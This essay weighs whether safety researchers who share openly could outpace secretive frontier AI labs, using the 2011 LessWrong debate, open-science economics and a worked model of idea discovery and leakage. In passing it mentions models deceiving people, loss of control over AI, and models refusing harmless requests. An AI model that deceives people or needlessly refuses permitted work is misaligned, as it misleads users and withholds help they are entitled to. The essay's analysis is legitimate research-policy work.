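# Can open sharing among AI safety researchers let them outpace secretive AI companies?

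## What is the claim, and what would it mean for safety work to get ahead?

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, or to find out whether they do. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Universities, non-profits and government institutes do safety research, and so do teams inside the frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. These labs also do much of the leading capability research. They compete for customers and investors, which gives them reasons to keep their findings secret. Since at least 2011, people who worry about the dangers of AI have argued over whether that secrecy is a weakness. Researchers who care about safety might learn faster and get ahead if they pool their findings while each company works alone.

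Safety is a property of a system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when the system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. Safety research produces knowledge of how to make systems safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, counts three kinds of method as safety knowledge: aligning models (making them pursue the goals their developers intended), seeing inside them, and testing them.

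Capability researchers show what a system can do, whereas safety researchers must show what it cannot be made to do, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). If a model passes 99.9 per cent of a safety test, the 0.1 per cent of cases it failed are the interesting ones. This is relevant to sharing because a failure found by one group can overturn a safety claim that many others were relying on.

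Economists distinguish open science from proprietary research. In open science, researchers publish their findings promptly, and whoever publishes first gets the credit. In proprietary research, the organisation that pays for the work keeps or owns the results so that it can profit from them. Either way, some of the benefit usually goes to others who did not pay for the research, which economists call a spillover. The dispute about sharing is largely about spillovers, because safety researchers want their findings to reach one another but cannot easily keep them from the companies.

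### The argument for sharing and the reply to it

One early exchange took place on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the finances of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute was a small non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI. It feared that a superhuman AI would probably have aims that left no room for human beings. Goertzel (2010) set out this argument and rejected its premises in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Commenters understood that the institute planned to build a safe AI of its own and was keeping its techniques secret, and some thought the secrecy was a serious mistake.

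One commenter argued, roughly, that openness would help well-meaning developers recognise one another and form a large cooperative network, so that they could reach advanced AI before anyone else. Giving away valuable work is a credible signal of good intentions because it requires a sacrifice, whereas anyone can simply declare them. Developers who refuse to share look selfish to those who do, and get no technical help from them. They can still take whatever code the network publishes, but the commenter thought this gain was small compared with the loss of the network's cooperation. The commenter also thought much of the secrecy would be futile, estimating that "inductive inference" (predicting and completing patterns) was about 80 per cent of the technical problem and expecting it to end up in the software of every phone.

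Two steps of this argument are in some tension. Sharing works as a signal only if the sharer gives something up, yet the commenter also held that rivals gain little from what the network shares. These can both be true if the sharer gives up something other than an advantage over rivals, such as the profit a company forgoes when it publishes something it could have sold. But then the signal is strongest from companies and weakest from a charity or a university department, which had little to sell. The threat of exclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a secretive company can still read the network's papers even if the network refuses to answer its questions.

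A proponent on the same forum later conceded that last point and offered another version of the claim. If building advanced AI takes some number of key ideas followed by months or years of engineering, they argued, open publication makes matters worse, because many teams start the engineering at about the same time and none can stop to work on safety without falling behind. In this view, safety-minded people have the advantage of a common purpose. They can pool their ideas and trust one another to keep them from outsiders, whereas a company held together by salaries will leak, since some of its staff will talk to other companies and others will favour openness on principle. The proponent therefore suggested circulating ideas about capability mainly among people already versed in safety, for instance by restricting who could read a post or by writing it so that only those who knew the safety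 literature could follow. They admitted that somebody might strip out the jargon and publish the idea elsewhere, and that people committed to safety were a small minority of AI researchers.

Advice to share can mean two things. One is to publish to the world and win through the size of the network. The other is to share only within a trusted group and win because outsiders cannot do the same. The second is a form of selective disclosure, which means publishing only some findings, or sharing them only with some people.

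The opposing claim is that publishing to the world favors a closed rival, which can read everything the open group finds while sharing nothing of its own, and so ends up with both sets of findings. Another participant in the 2011 thread said that openness ended up "giving the bad guys an asymmetric advantage". Suppose five open teams make four discoveries each and a closed company makes six. By sharing, each open team goes from four discoveries to twenty. The company, if it reads and can use everything they publish, goes from six to twenty-six. Sharing has helped every open team greatly, as its advocates promised, but all of them are still behind the company. For the advocates to be right, the company must be able to use only part of what it reads, or use it late, or sharing must lead the open teams to discoveries they would not otherwise have made.

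### What "getting ahead" could mean

The arithmetic measures the number of discoveries, which may not be what matters. People who say safety researchers could outpace the companies have at least three outcomes in mind.

Safety work could get ahead in three senses. The first, *arriving first*, means that safety-minded developers build advanced AI before anybody else does. Both forum arguments were about this sense. The second, *being ready in time*, means that the knowledge needed to make a dangerous capability safe exists before the capability does, whoever builds it. The race is against time rather than other developers, so researchers who publish a safety method want companies to adopt it. The third, *growing faster*, means that safety knowledge grows at a higher rate than capability. This leaves open where each of them started, so safety knowledge could grow faster and still be behind.

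An invented example shows that these do not always occur together. Suppose that a dangerous AI system will become possible in 24 months, and that researchers now have a tenth of the knowledge they would need to control it. Their knowledge doubles every nine months, while capability doubles every twelve. Safety knowledge grows faster than capability throughout, but a tenfold increase takes about 30 months, so it comes six months late. If the most careful developer in the world builds the system at month 24, safety-minded people have also got there first, but they still don't know how to control it. Suppose instead that researchers start with four-fifths of the knowledge they need, and that it doubles only every three years. Safety knowledge now grows more slowly than capability, but the researchers finish within a year, with twelve months to spare, even if the company that builds the system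 never cared about safety.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the danger as a hazard rate, meaning the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet. Nobody knows the real rate, but a hazard of 0.01 a month, for example, would add up to 0.12 over a year, making the probability of catastrophe within that year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. If better safety knowledge halved the hazard, the probability would be about 6 per cent. On this view, readiness is a matter of degree, and each finding continues to protect later, stronger models. According to the paper, however, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

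Openness can look better or worse than secrecy depending on which of these meanings is used. Another commenter in the 2011 thread defended secrecy with a set of odds, later described as exaggerated for effect. The commenter gave the institute's AI an 80 per cent chance of being unsafe, and anyone else's a chance above 99 per cent. The institute had a 10 per cent chance of building its AI first if it kept its designs secret, and less than 1 per cent if it published them. If the 99 and 1 per cent limits are treated as exact, secrecy more than doubles the chance that the first advanced AI is safe, from 1.2 per cent with publication (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) to 2.9 per cent (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01).

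The result depends, however, on the commenter's assumption that publishing would change none of the other odds, so that no rival could build a safer AI by reading the institute's designs. If publication raised a rival's chance of building a safe system from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the total chance under publication would be about 3.2 per cent. Openness would then be the better choice, even though the institute would have almost no chance of finishing first. Someone replied in the thread that a public safety design could attract funding and collaborators, and that whoever won might use it, but called the plan impossible because it would require separating the part that makes an AI safe from the part that makes it capable.

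Trying to reach a dangerous level of capability first can also make it harder to be ready for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers have less time to study them there. Much safety research consists of such study, so the expected amount of safety knowledge is lower at every level, including the dangerous one. Slowing capability research can therefore help safety knowledge gain on capability, even if no researcher learns faster. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and the safety research can continue while the capability research is paused.

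It is doubtful that safety research can keep growing faster than capability research, for a reason that has little to do with secrecy. AI systems now do part of AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that this could speed up both capability and safety research. But safety is harder to measure, so it may be harder to accelerate. An automated researcher makes quick progress where it can check its own results, and it is easier to check for a higher score on a capability test than for the absence of a hidden fault.

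### What there is to be open about

"Openness" also needs a careful definition, since an AI developer could share many different things. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, lists source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and treats openness about each as a separate matter of degree. A company could, for example, publish its safety tests in full without disclosing how it trains its models.

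Findings are the ideas and results that appear in a paper, while code is the working program. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, judged papers and data more necessary to research than code and less dangerous to release, because it is hard to rebuild a program from its description. A paper may leave out the many small settings a result depends on, and a program may behave differently on different hardware. AI models that write code have since made rebuilding easier, so publishing findings while withholding code offers less protection than it did in 2016.

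Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Unlike findings and code, they are the finished product. Anyone with a copy and sufficient hardware can run the model, study its internals, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, without understanding how the developer made it. The developer cannot recall the copies. Weights may be more valuable than any number of papers, both to outside safety researchers and to people who want the model's abilities without paying to train it.

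Openness about safety methods means publishing the techniques developers use to test, monitor or align their models. Developers can also be open about capabilities, which means disclosing what a model can do, including anything dangerous, without necessarily explaining how it gained those abilities. Disclosing capabilities gives governments and researchers time to prepare, but it also shows competitors what is possible, which may be enough to make them pursue it. Krakovna distinguishes both kinds of technical information from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, its forecasts and who sits on its ethics board.

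The 2011 thread and Krakovna both discussed a version of a compromise in which developers would publish the part of an AI that specifies its goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them. Outsiders could then inspect the goals without being able to build the system. The idea suits a program whose goal is in its own block of code, but it suits current language models poorly. Training shapes a model's abilities and tendencies together, in the same weights, and nobody can yet separate them cleanly.

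## Why do scientists share their findings, and when do they hold back?

Economists explain sharing mostly by rewards, while the 2011 forum argument treated it as a sign of good intentions. The economists first asked how anyone could make a living by producing knowledge that others can use without paying.

### Why markets underfund research

Most of this work builds on papers by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Both started from the fact that using knowledge does not use it up. *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (David, 2003) quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another. Any number of laboratories can use the same finding at once, so the most efficient price for it is zero or the cost of passing it on, but at that price nobody recovers the cost of the research.

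Charging more is difficult anyway, as Arrow (1962) showed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers cannot tell what a finding is worth until they know it, and by then they have it. A company that keeps a finding for its own use still reveals some of it by using it, and its employees take what they know to their next job. Patents capture only part of the value. If someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, and the news prompts another inventor to test related metals, that inventor is also using the discovery and ought to pay for it, but no workable patent law could enforce that.

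Arrow expected private companies to spend too little on research because it is risky and they capture only some of its benefits. He thought the shortfall would be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. A company can protect its profit by keeping a finding secret, but then nobody else can build on it, which makes research as a whole less efficient. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not seek a profit, would have to fund research.

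Nelson (1959) also argued that universities and public laboratories were usually better places for basic research because they were more likely to publish the results. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) thought it simplistic to treat universities merely as a remedy for market failure. He thought an explanation also had to cover how scientific communities work.

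### Credit for being first

Dasgupta and David offered such an explanation in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and again in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). In David's later summary, it starts from the fact that an employer can see whether scientists turn up at the laboratory but not how well they are thinking, so at least part of their reward has to depend on results. Results are valuable mainly when they are new. A mine owner pays as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but a second paper reporting the same discovery is worth far less than the first.

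The reward therefore goes to whoever makes a discovery first, and scientists can prove they were first only by publishing, which lets others check the result and judge its importance. Most people would avoid a career that paid only those who came first, so universities also provide a basic salary, usually for teaching. Because other researchers judge the work, scientists have a reason to choose problems whose solutions will help other people's research.

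A company profits from a finding for as long as its competitors cannot use it, so proprietary research rewards secrecy or ownership. In *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) argue that science and technology differ only in how research is rewarded, not in the type of knowledge or the method of inquiry. David (2001) writes in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’* that university and company scientists with the same training work in much the same way. A chemist who leaves a university for a company may stop publishing even if her views on openness haven't changed.

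Openness is also fairly recent. Medieval alchemists and craftsmen guarded their methods, and merchants hid their trade routes. David dates open science to the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries and attributes it partly to patronage by Renaissance princes. The research they paid for was becoming too mathematical for them to judge, so they came to rely on a scholar's reputation among other scholars.

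A researcher's employer matters especially in fields where the same finding can be published for credit or used for profit. Nelson counts computer science among the fields where researchers pursue understanding and practical use together, and he admits that in 1959 he wrongly assumed nobody could patent basic findings. Much AI research has both uses, since a better training method can become a paper or a product.

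Credit for being first encourages scientists to publish finished results, but it gives them no reason to share anything earlier. A scientist racing for a result has as much reason to keep quiet as a company does. David acknowledges this conflict between cooperating and racing, and says it reduces access to raw data. It also reduces documentation, which takes time to write and earns its author little credit.

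### Why companies let their scientists publish

Many companies let their scientists publish. One possible reason is that scientists like publishing enough to accept lower pay for it. Another is that a company whose staff take part in open science learns of discoveries sooner, which could allow it to pay them more. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, a working paper published in a journal in 2004, tried to find out which effect was larger.

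Stern surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them at the end of a postdoctoral position. The main sample was 66 people with 166 job offers between them. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25 per cent less, or roughly $15,000 a year at the sample's average salary of just over $60,000. Across all the offers, there was almost no relation between salary and permission to publish. But companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who can command higher salaries, and this would hide any discount in a comparison between different people.

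The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the fewer than 10 per cent of offers that did not allow publishing. It also shrank, and became only marginally significant, when Stern left out university jobs. Still, it suggests that scientists' desire to publish is strong enough to affect their salaries.

That leaves the question of why some companies refuse. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, model the decision as a bargain. The scientist wants pay and recognition, while the company wants profit and knows that publishing may help a competitor. In a simplified version without patents, the two of them together do better by publishing if

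K > p × Δ

where K is what the recognition is worth to the scientist, p is how much publishing raises the probability that a competitor cuts into the company's profit, and Δ is the profit lost if that happens. If they publish, the scientist accepts a lower salary and both are better off.

Suppose the recognition from publishing is worth $50,000 to a scientist, and publishing raises the probability of losing the profit by one percentage point. With $2 million of profit at stake, the expected loss is $20,000, less than the recognition is worth, so the scientist publishes. With $1 billion at stake, the expected loss is $10 million, and no scientist can take a pay cut big enough to cover it. Frontier labs could therefore become more secretive about capability research because the stakes have risen, even if their researchers want to publish as much as ever.

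Patents make publishing safer because they can stop competitors from copying a finding they have read about. This may be why open science is so common in the pharmaceutical industry, where patents are strong. Publishing can still reduce patent holders' licence sales, since later researchers who can learn from the paper may not need to buy a licence. Patents probably protect a frontier AI lab less, because the lab can seldom see how rivals train their models and would struggle to discover that one had copied its method.

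Gans and colleagues also show how a field can get stuck with no one publishing. Part of a scientist's recognition comes from later researchers who cite the work, and they can cite it only if they publish too. When the immediate recognition is too small to justify publishing, scientists may all withhold their findings because they expect later researchers to do the same.

### Which research belongs in a university

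In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) draw the boundary between university and company research without relying on spillovers. In their model, a university lets scientists choose what to work on, and they accept lower pay in return. A company pays more but can direct scientists to the most valuable task.

In their example, a drug will be worth $10 billion if all ten stages of research succeed. A scientist costs $100,000 a year at a university and $200,000 at a company. At the last stage, success yields the full $10 billion, so it is worth paying extra to keep everybody on the task. At the first stage, the other nine may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, so success at the first is worth about $10 million. It may then be better to hire scientists at the lower cost and accept that some will work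 on something else.

For a single scientist, let V be the value of completing the stage, p the probability that the scientist completes it if they work on it, and z the extra pay they would want for doing work they dislike. Whenever the scientist would have preferred to work on something else, the company gains pV by directing them and pays them an extra z. The research is therefore better done in the company if pV > z. If scientists would choose other work half the time, the $100,000 difference in pay implies that z is $200,000. The company should then do the first stage only if p is above 2 per cent, but the last stage if p is above 0.002 per cent.

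By this reasoning, much safety research belongs in universities and non-profits. A study of how a model represents its goals may be far from any product, whereas making a model follow instructions more reliably helps to sell it now. But the freedom that makes university research cheap is a drawback when the research must be ready in time. A company can move its whole staff to an urgent safety problem within a week. Nobody can reassign an open community that way, although funders can try to attract people to the problem.

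### Do academics share in practice?

Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed geneticists and other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health for *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002). They wrote to 2,893 people and 1,849 replied. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published research, 47 per cent had been refused at least once in the previous three years. About 10 per cent of all such requests failed, and 28 per cent of geneticists said that refusals had prevented them from confirming published results.

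Only 12 per cent admitted having refused a request themselves. Perhaps a minority of scientists refuse often, or people remember others' refusals better than their own. Of the geneticists who had withheld something, 80 per cent said that providing it would have taken too much effort, 64 per cent wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 per cent wanted to protect their own. Most requests succeeded, but they concerned published work, where the norm of sharing is strongest and scientists have less to lose than with unpublished work.

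Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured what scientists lose when a competitor publishes first. They studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Its records show when two teams were working on the same structure. *Scooped!* (2025) found that losing teams were only slightly less likely to publish. Their papers received about 20 per cent fewer citations and were 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal, but they still got 42 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. Most scientists Hill and Stein surveyed in the field expected a much heavier loss. Researchers may therefore be more secretive than their own interests require.

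Racing to publish first can also lower the quality of research. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that scientists competed most to determine the structures of the most promising proteins, and that they finished these structures faster and less accurately. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. If safety researchers respond the same way, they will do their hastiest work on the most important questions and have little reason to repeat one another's tests.

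### What safety researchers gain and lose by sharing

Safety researchers in universities work for credit, like other academics. Those in non-profits depend on donors, many of whom, like the Renaissance princes, must rely on what other researchers think. Neither group usually has much to sell, so by sharing they mainly risk losing their lead over other safety researchers. They will probably publish finished work readily but be slower to share early ideas and failed experiments. This is a problem for the forum argument, which depends on people pooling ideas while those ideas are still useful to one another. The desire for credit for being first will not persuade them to do this, though a common purpose may.

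Safety researchers at frontier labs need their employer's permission to publish, but they may get it more easily than capability researchers do. When one company's model cannot do a task, a competitor can show that its own model can, and the customer switches. Serious safety failures are rarer, so a company cannot easily prove that its model is safer than the one that failed, and customers may lose confidence in AI generally. A large enough catastrophe would leave no customers for any company. A lab may therefore want its competitors to have its safety findings.

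Suppose four labs each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident this year, and an accident at any of them costs every lab $1 billion. One lab can develop a method that halves a lab's chance of an accident. If it keeps the method to itself, the expected number of accidents falls by 0.05, saving the lab an expected $50 million. If it gives the method to the other three, the expected number falls by 0.2, saving it an expected $200 million.

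The other labs also save $200 million each, so the method is worth $800 million to the industry. The lab that develops it will spend no more than $200 million, and would rather wait for a competitor to pay. Nelson and Arrow described this underinvestment, which is even larger if we count harm to the public.

The conclusion changes if customers respond to an accident by switching to the responsible lab's rivals. Suppose an accident costs only that lab money and brings each rival $200 million in new business. Giving the method away then costs its inventor $30 million in expected business (3 × 0.05 × $200 million) and saves it nothing. Some safety work resembles this case. Customers can see within minutes which model refuses fewer harmless requests, so a lab that has learned to avoid needless refusals has a selling point and a reason to keep the method secret. The incentive to share should be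 strongest for methods that prevent rare and severe failures.

Labs probably also have a stronger incentive to share methods than evidence of their own failures. A lab that publishes a way to detect deception in models helps protect the whole industry, but if it publishes cases where its own model deceived people, the bad publicity falls mainly on that lab.

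## How fast does each side go when the closed rival can read the open side's work?

The earlier example of five open teams and a closed company counted discoveries but left out how long they take, and it assumed that the company could use everything it read. Bostrom adds timing in a small model in a footnote. He calls the model too simple to be realistic, but we can use it to estimate roughly how publishing affects each side's speed.

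### The key-ideas model

Suppose that building an advanced AI takes k key ideas. Each idea turns up by chance, at an average rate of r per researcher per year, and finding one makes the others neither easier nor harder to find. If n people work together, the probability that they have a particular idea by year y is

1 − e^(−rny)

They need all k ideas, and the probability that they have them all is this expression to the power k.

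A pooled group's advantage over a lone team therefore grows with k. Suppose the team has 20 researchers, the pool has 100, and r is 0.01, so that one researcher working alone would take a century on average to find a given idea. After three years, the team has a 45 per cent chance of having found any particular idea, and the pool has a 95 per cent chance. If the project needs only one idea, the pool is about twice as likely as the team to have finished. If it needs ten, the pool has a 60 per cent chance of having finished and the team has about a 1 in 3,000 chance. The team has probably found four or five of the ten by then, but it can't build anything without the rest.

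The advantage in average time does not grow with k. While all k ideas are missing, any of them counts as progress, so the first arrives after 1/(krn) years on average. The next takes 1/((k − 1)rn) years, and so on down to the last, which takes 1/(rn). Together they take

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (rn)

For ten ideas, the sum in the first brackets is 2.93. A group five times as large finishes in a fifth of the time, however many ideas it needs.

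Luck matters less when each side needs more ideas. If a pool of 100 races a closed company of 40 that cannot read its work, the company finishes first 29 per cent of the time when one idea is enough, but only about 6 per cent of the time when each side needs ten. A small group may find one idea early by luck, but it will seldom be lucky with all ten. *Scientific collaboration* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2015) reports a similar result from its own deliberately crude model, in which small differences in efficiency can produce large differences in success when the credit goes to whoever finishes first.

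Bostrom concludes that if all developers work in secret, a large group's chance of winning is more than proportional to its size. If they all publish, and the winner is whoever adds the last idea to a shared pool, the chance is roughly proportional to size. Universal openness therefore helps small groups. Neither case covers safety researchers who publish while a company keeps its work secret. Their chance depends on how much the company gains from reading what they publish.

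### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The open side has 100 researchers in five teams of 20, and the closed company has 40. Both sides need the same ten ideas, and r is again 0.01.

An open team working alone needs 14.6 years on average, though the quickest of the five needs about 8.6 because one of them is likely to be lucky. If the teams pool their ideas as they find them, they need 2.9 years. The company needs 7.3 years by itself, so the pool is far ahead as long as the company learns nothing from it. But if the company can use everything as soon as the pool publishes it, the company draws on the work of 140 researchers and needs 2.1 years.

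In that extreme case the pool cannot finish first, even by luck, because the company always has every idea the pool has. The pool can at best tie, which happens about a third of the time, when the company has not found the pool's last needed idea on its own.

The truth will usually lie somewhere between no leakage and complete leakage. Let the leakage share, L, be the fraction of the open group's published findings that also helps its closed rival. If the pool has N_S people and the rival has N_C, the rival goes as fast as a group of N_C + L × N_S would. The pool is ahead, on average, only if N_S is larger than that, which means

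L < 1 − N_C/N_S

In the example, at a leakage share of 0.3, the company takes 4.2 years and the pool leads by 1.3 years. They are level at the limit of 0.6, and the company leads above that.

A pool that cannot get ahead may still be right to share. If m equal teams work alone, each has N_S/m people against the rival's N_C. If they share, each has the benefit of N_S people, but the rival now has the benefit of N_C + L × N_S. Sharing improves the open teams' pace relative to the rival's if

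L < (m − 1) × N_C/N_S

Here the right-hand side is 1.6 and L cannot be more than 1, so sharing improves the teams' relative pace even if everything leaks. Each team goes from half the company's speed to 71 per cent of it, and the average gap falls from 7.3 years to 10 months. The 2011 forum dispute was partly about this. Those who favored openness could be right that sharing helps open teams catch up, while their opponents were right that a company that reads everything stays ahead.

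Sharing can also backfire if there are few open teams and the rival is small. Suppose the 100 open researchers form two teams of 50. Each is already faster than the company of 40, and sharing improves their relative pace only if L is below 0.4. If L is 0.7, sharing gives each team the benefit of 100 researchers and the company the benefit of 110, so the teams would do better against this company by not sharing.

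### A rival ten times the size of the pool

Frontier labs are generally much larger than the safety groups outside them, so the company in the example should be bigger. If it has 1,000 researchers instead of 40 and everything else stays the same, the average times are as follows:

| | Company of 40 | Company of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One open team working alone | 14.6 years | 14.6 years |
| The open pool of 100 | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
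| The company, reading nothing | 7.3 years | 3.5 months |
| The company, using all the pool's findings | 2.1 years | 3.2 months |

Reading all of the open teams' work makes the larger company only a tenth faster, while pooling that work makes each open team five times as fast. Sharing therefore raises an open team's speed from a fiftieth of the company's to an eleventh.

The pool still never gets ahead on average. To be ahead, it would need L to be below 1 − 10, or −9, and a leakage share can't be negative. Secrecy would not help, since the company would finish first even without reading the pool's work. Against a rival this large, the pool has no lead for publishing to give away, and it can't expect to finish first unless it has some advantage that the model leaves out.

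The size of r doesn't change the order of the figures in the table. If the ideas were ten times harder to find, every figure would be ten times larger.

### Sharing inside the pool

The pool's 2.9 years depend on open teams sharing each idea as soon as they have it. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) models when researchers would want to share this way. In the simplest version of the model, a project's steps come in a fixed order. Someone who completes a step can announce it, or can keep it quiet and start on the next while everyone else is stuck. The reward for each step goes to the first person who announces it.

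If n equally able researchers always announce their results, they finish the project n times as fast as one would alone. If only the last step is rewarded, each does best by keeping earlier results secret, and a long project takes longer than it would with sharing by a factor proportional to n. In an example with two equal researchers and two steps, where the first step is twice as easy as the second, both keep the first result secret if the second carries more than four times the reward. When the steps follow a single sequence, rewarding them roughly in proportion to their difficulty is enough to make immediate sharing worthwhile.

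This is a problem for anyone who hopes that safety-minded developers will build advanced AI first, because most of the reward in that race comes at the end, which leads researchers to withhold results. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes an earlier model by Boyer in which the risk of losing the larger race can instead persuade researchers to publish intermediate results and take the credit they are sure of. But if the open teams hold back half of what they find until the race is over, they have much less than 100 people's worth of ideas to work with.

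### Reading takes time and skill

Bostrom points out that copying and implementing an idea takes time, so whoever had it first has a short monopoly even without secrecy or patents. In the example with a company of 40, if everything leaks but the company needs six months to copy each idea, the pool finishes first about 46 per cent of the time. If copying takes a year, the figure is about 56 per cent. If copying is instant, the pool can never finish first. A delay helps the pool much less against the company of 1,000, which usually finds all ten ideas by itself before the year is up.

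Copying also takes skill. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly to be able to understand other people's research, an ability they called absorptive capacity. In their model, a company's new knowledge is the sum of its own research and a fraction of what others have made public, and the fraction rises as the company does more research. For a group that publishes everything, this fraction is the leakage share. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, conclude that openness does not let everyone use knowledge without effort.

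Cohen and Levinthal expected a company's own research to matter most when outside findings, such as basic research from universities, are not aimed at its needs. It also matters more in fields where each result builds on earlier ones, and in fast-moving fields, where keeping up takes a larger staff. All of this applies to AI, which suggests that a bank or a small start-up will get little from a technical paper on how models represent their goals, while a frontier lab can use most of it.

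The leakage share therefore depends on who the rival is. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, show that when absorbing research takes effort, the effective spillover is smaller than the amount published would suggest. One formula they discuss, by Kamien and Zang, gives a way to put numbers on this. Applied to the example, it makes the leakage share

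L = (1 − δ) × (N_C/N_S)^δ

where δ is the difficulty of absorbing the research, from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). For the company of 40, a difficulty of 0.25 lowers L from 1 to 0.6, which is just enough for a tie. A difficulty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.32, and the company then needs 4.1 years. For the company of 1,000, the formula gives more than 1 at either level of difficulty. Leahy and Neary warn that it can break down in this way when one firm does far more research than the others, but the direction is plausible. A very large company can probably absorb whatever a small group publishes.

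Open teams have to absorb one another's work as well, and here the simple calculation flatters them. It treats the pool as a single group in which everybody at once knows what anybody knows. Suppose instead that an open team can use only a fraction A of the other teams' findings. It then goes as fast as 20 + 80A researchers, while the company goes as fast as 40 + 100L. The team is ahead only if

L < 0.8A − 0.2

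The limit is 0.6 if A is 1, as before, and falls to 0.4 if A is 0.75. If the company reads as well as the open teams do (L equals A), no value of A puts the team ahead. With the Kamien and Zang formula and a difficulty of 0.25, each open team has the benefit of only 62 researchers and the company about 100, because the company's larger staff makes it a better reader.

This seems to me the condition on which the argument for openness depends, when the aim is to arrive first.

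When open teams publish their work to the world, the company can read the same papers they do. Open teams that are each smaller than the company therefore get ahead only if they learn from one another much better than the company learns from them.

Unwritten knowledge could give the open researchers that advantage. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, count knowing who knows what, and who can help with which problem, as part of an organisation's ability to learn. Suppose the company of 40 can use nine of the ten ideas as soon as the pool publishes them, but the tenth is a knack that no paper conveys. The company has to work it out alone, and its average time rises from 2.1 years to 3.2. If the open researchers visit one another and explain the knack in person, they still need 2.9 years and finish slightly sooner than the company.

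If the five teams communicate only through papers, they have as much trouble passing know-how to each other as the company has picking it up. The first team to get all ten ideas still does so in 2.9 years on average, but a typical team takes 5.7. The company could also hire someone who has the know-how, which the model leaves out.

### When safety and capability need different ideas

So far both sides have needed the same ten ideas, as they would in a race to build the same thing. If the pool instead aims to have safety measures ready in time, it looks for ideas that make a dangerous capability safe, while the company looks for ideas that produce the capability. L then becomes the share of the pool's safety findings that also speed up capability research. It is probably lower for tests of whether a model deceives people than for better ways to train one.

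Write H(k) for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If safety needs s ideas and capability needs c, safety is ready first, on average, when

L < H(c)/H(s) − N_C/N_S

When safety and capability need ten ideas each, the limit on L is again 0.6. If safety needs five ideas and capability needs twenty, the pool of 100 finishes in 2.3 years. The company of 40 needs 9.0 years alone and 2.6 with complete leakage, so safety is ready first on average at any L, though with complete leakage the margin is so small that bad luck could put capability first. If safety needs twenty ideas and capability needs five, the pool takes 3.6 years and the company takes 5.7 alone, but safety comes too late on average if L is above about 0.23.

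Quadrupling the number of ideas from five to 20 adds only 58 per cent to the time, because researchers can look for all of them at once. Where each idea depends on the one before, as in the simplest version of Banerjee and colleagues' model, the average time is k/(rn), so four times as many ideas take four times as long. The pool would then need 20 years to find 20 safety ideas, and the company would need 12.5 years to find five capability ideas even if it read none of the pool's work, so secrecy could not make the safety work ready in time.

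By the same arithmetic, a small group can finish first if its task is short enough. Suppose safety needs two such steps and capability needs thirty. The pool of 100 takes two years on average. The company of 1,000 takes three years alone, or 2.7 with complete leakage, so safety is ready first even though the company is ten times the size. The pool could never expect to beat this company to the capability.

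Nobody knows whether safety needs fewer ideas, and the comparison may be less favourable than this. Some safety ideas may be impossible to find until the capability exists and researchers can study it, so the search for them would start later than the search for capability ideas. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many people, as Bostrom mentions. If 100 safety researchers achieve only what 50 would in the model, every safety time above doubles, and in the last example safety takes four years and comes too late. Bostrom adds that safety work is likely to be fairly open anyway, so a general move towards openness in AI would speed up capability research more than safety research.

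Being ready in time also requires the company to use what the open researchers find. A company that does no safety research of its own may lack the expertise to apply a published safety method, even when it wants to. The open side is more likely to arrive first if its rival is poor at using published work, but being ready in time requires a rival that uses safety papers well and gets little from them that helps with capability.

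## Does sharing measurably speed up research?

In the key-ideas model, five teams that pool their ideas each become five times as fast. Economists have measured much smaller gains. Most careful studies find that freer access to earlier findings increases later work by 10% to 50%.

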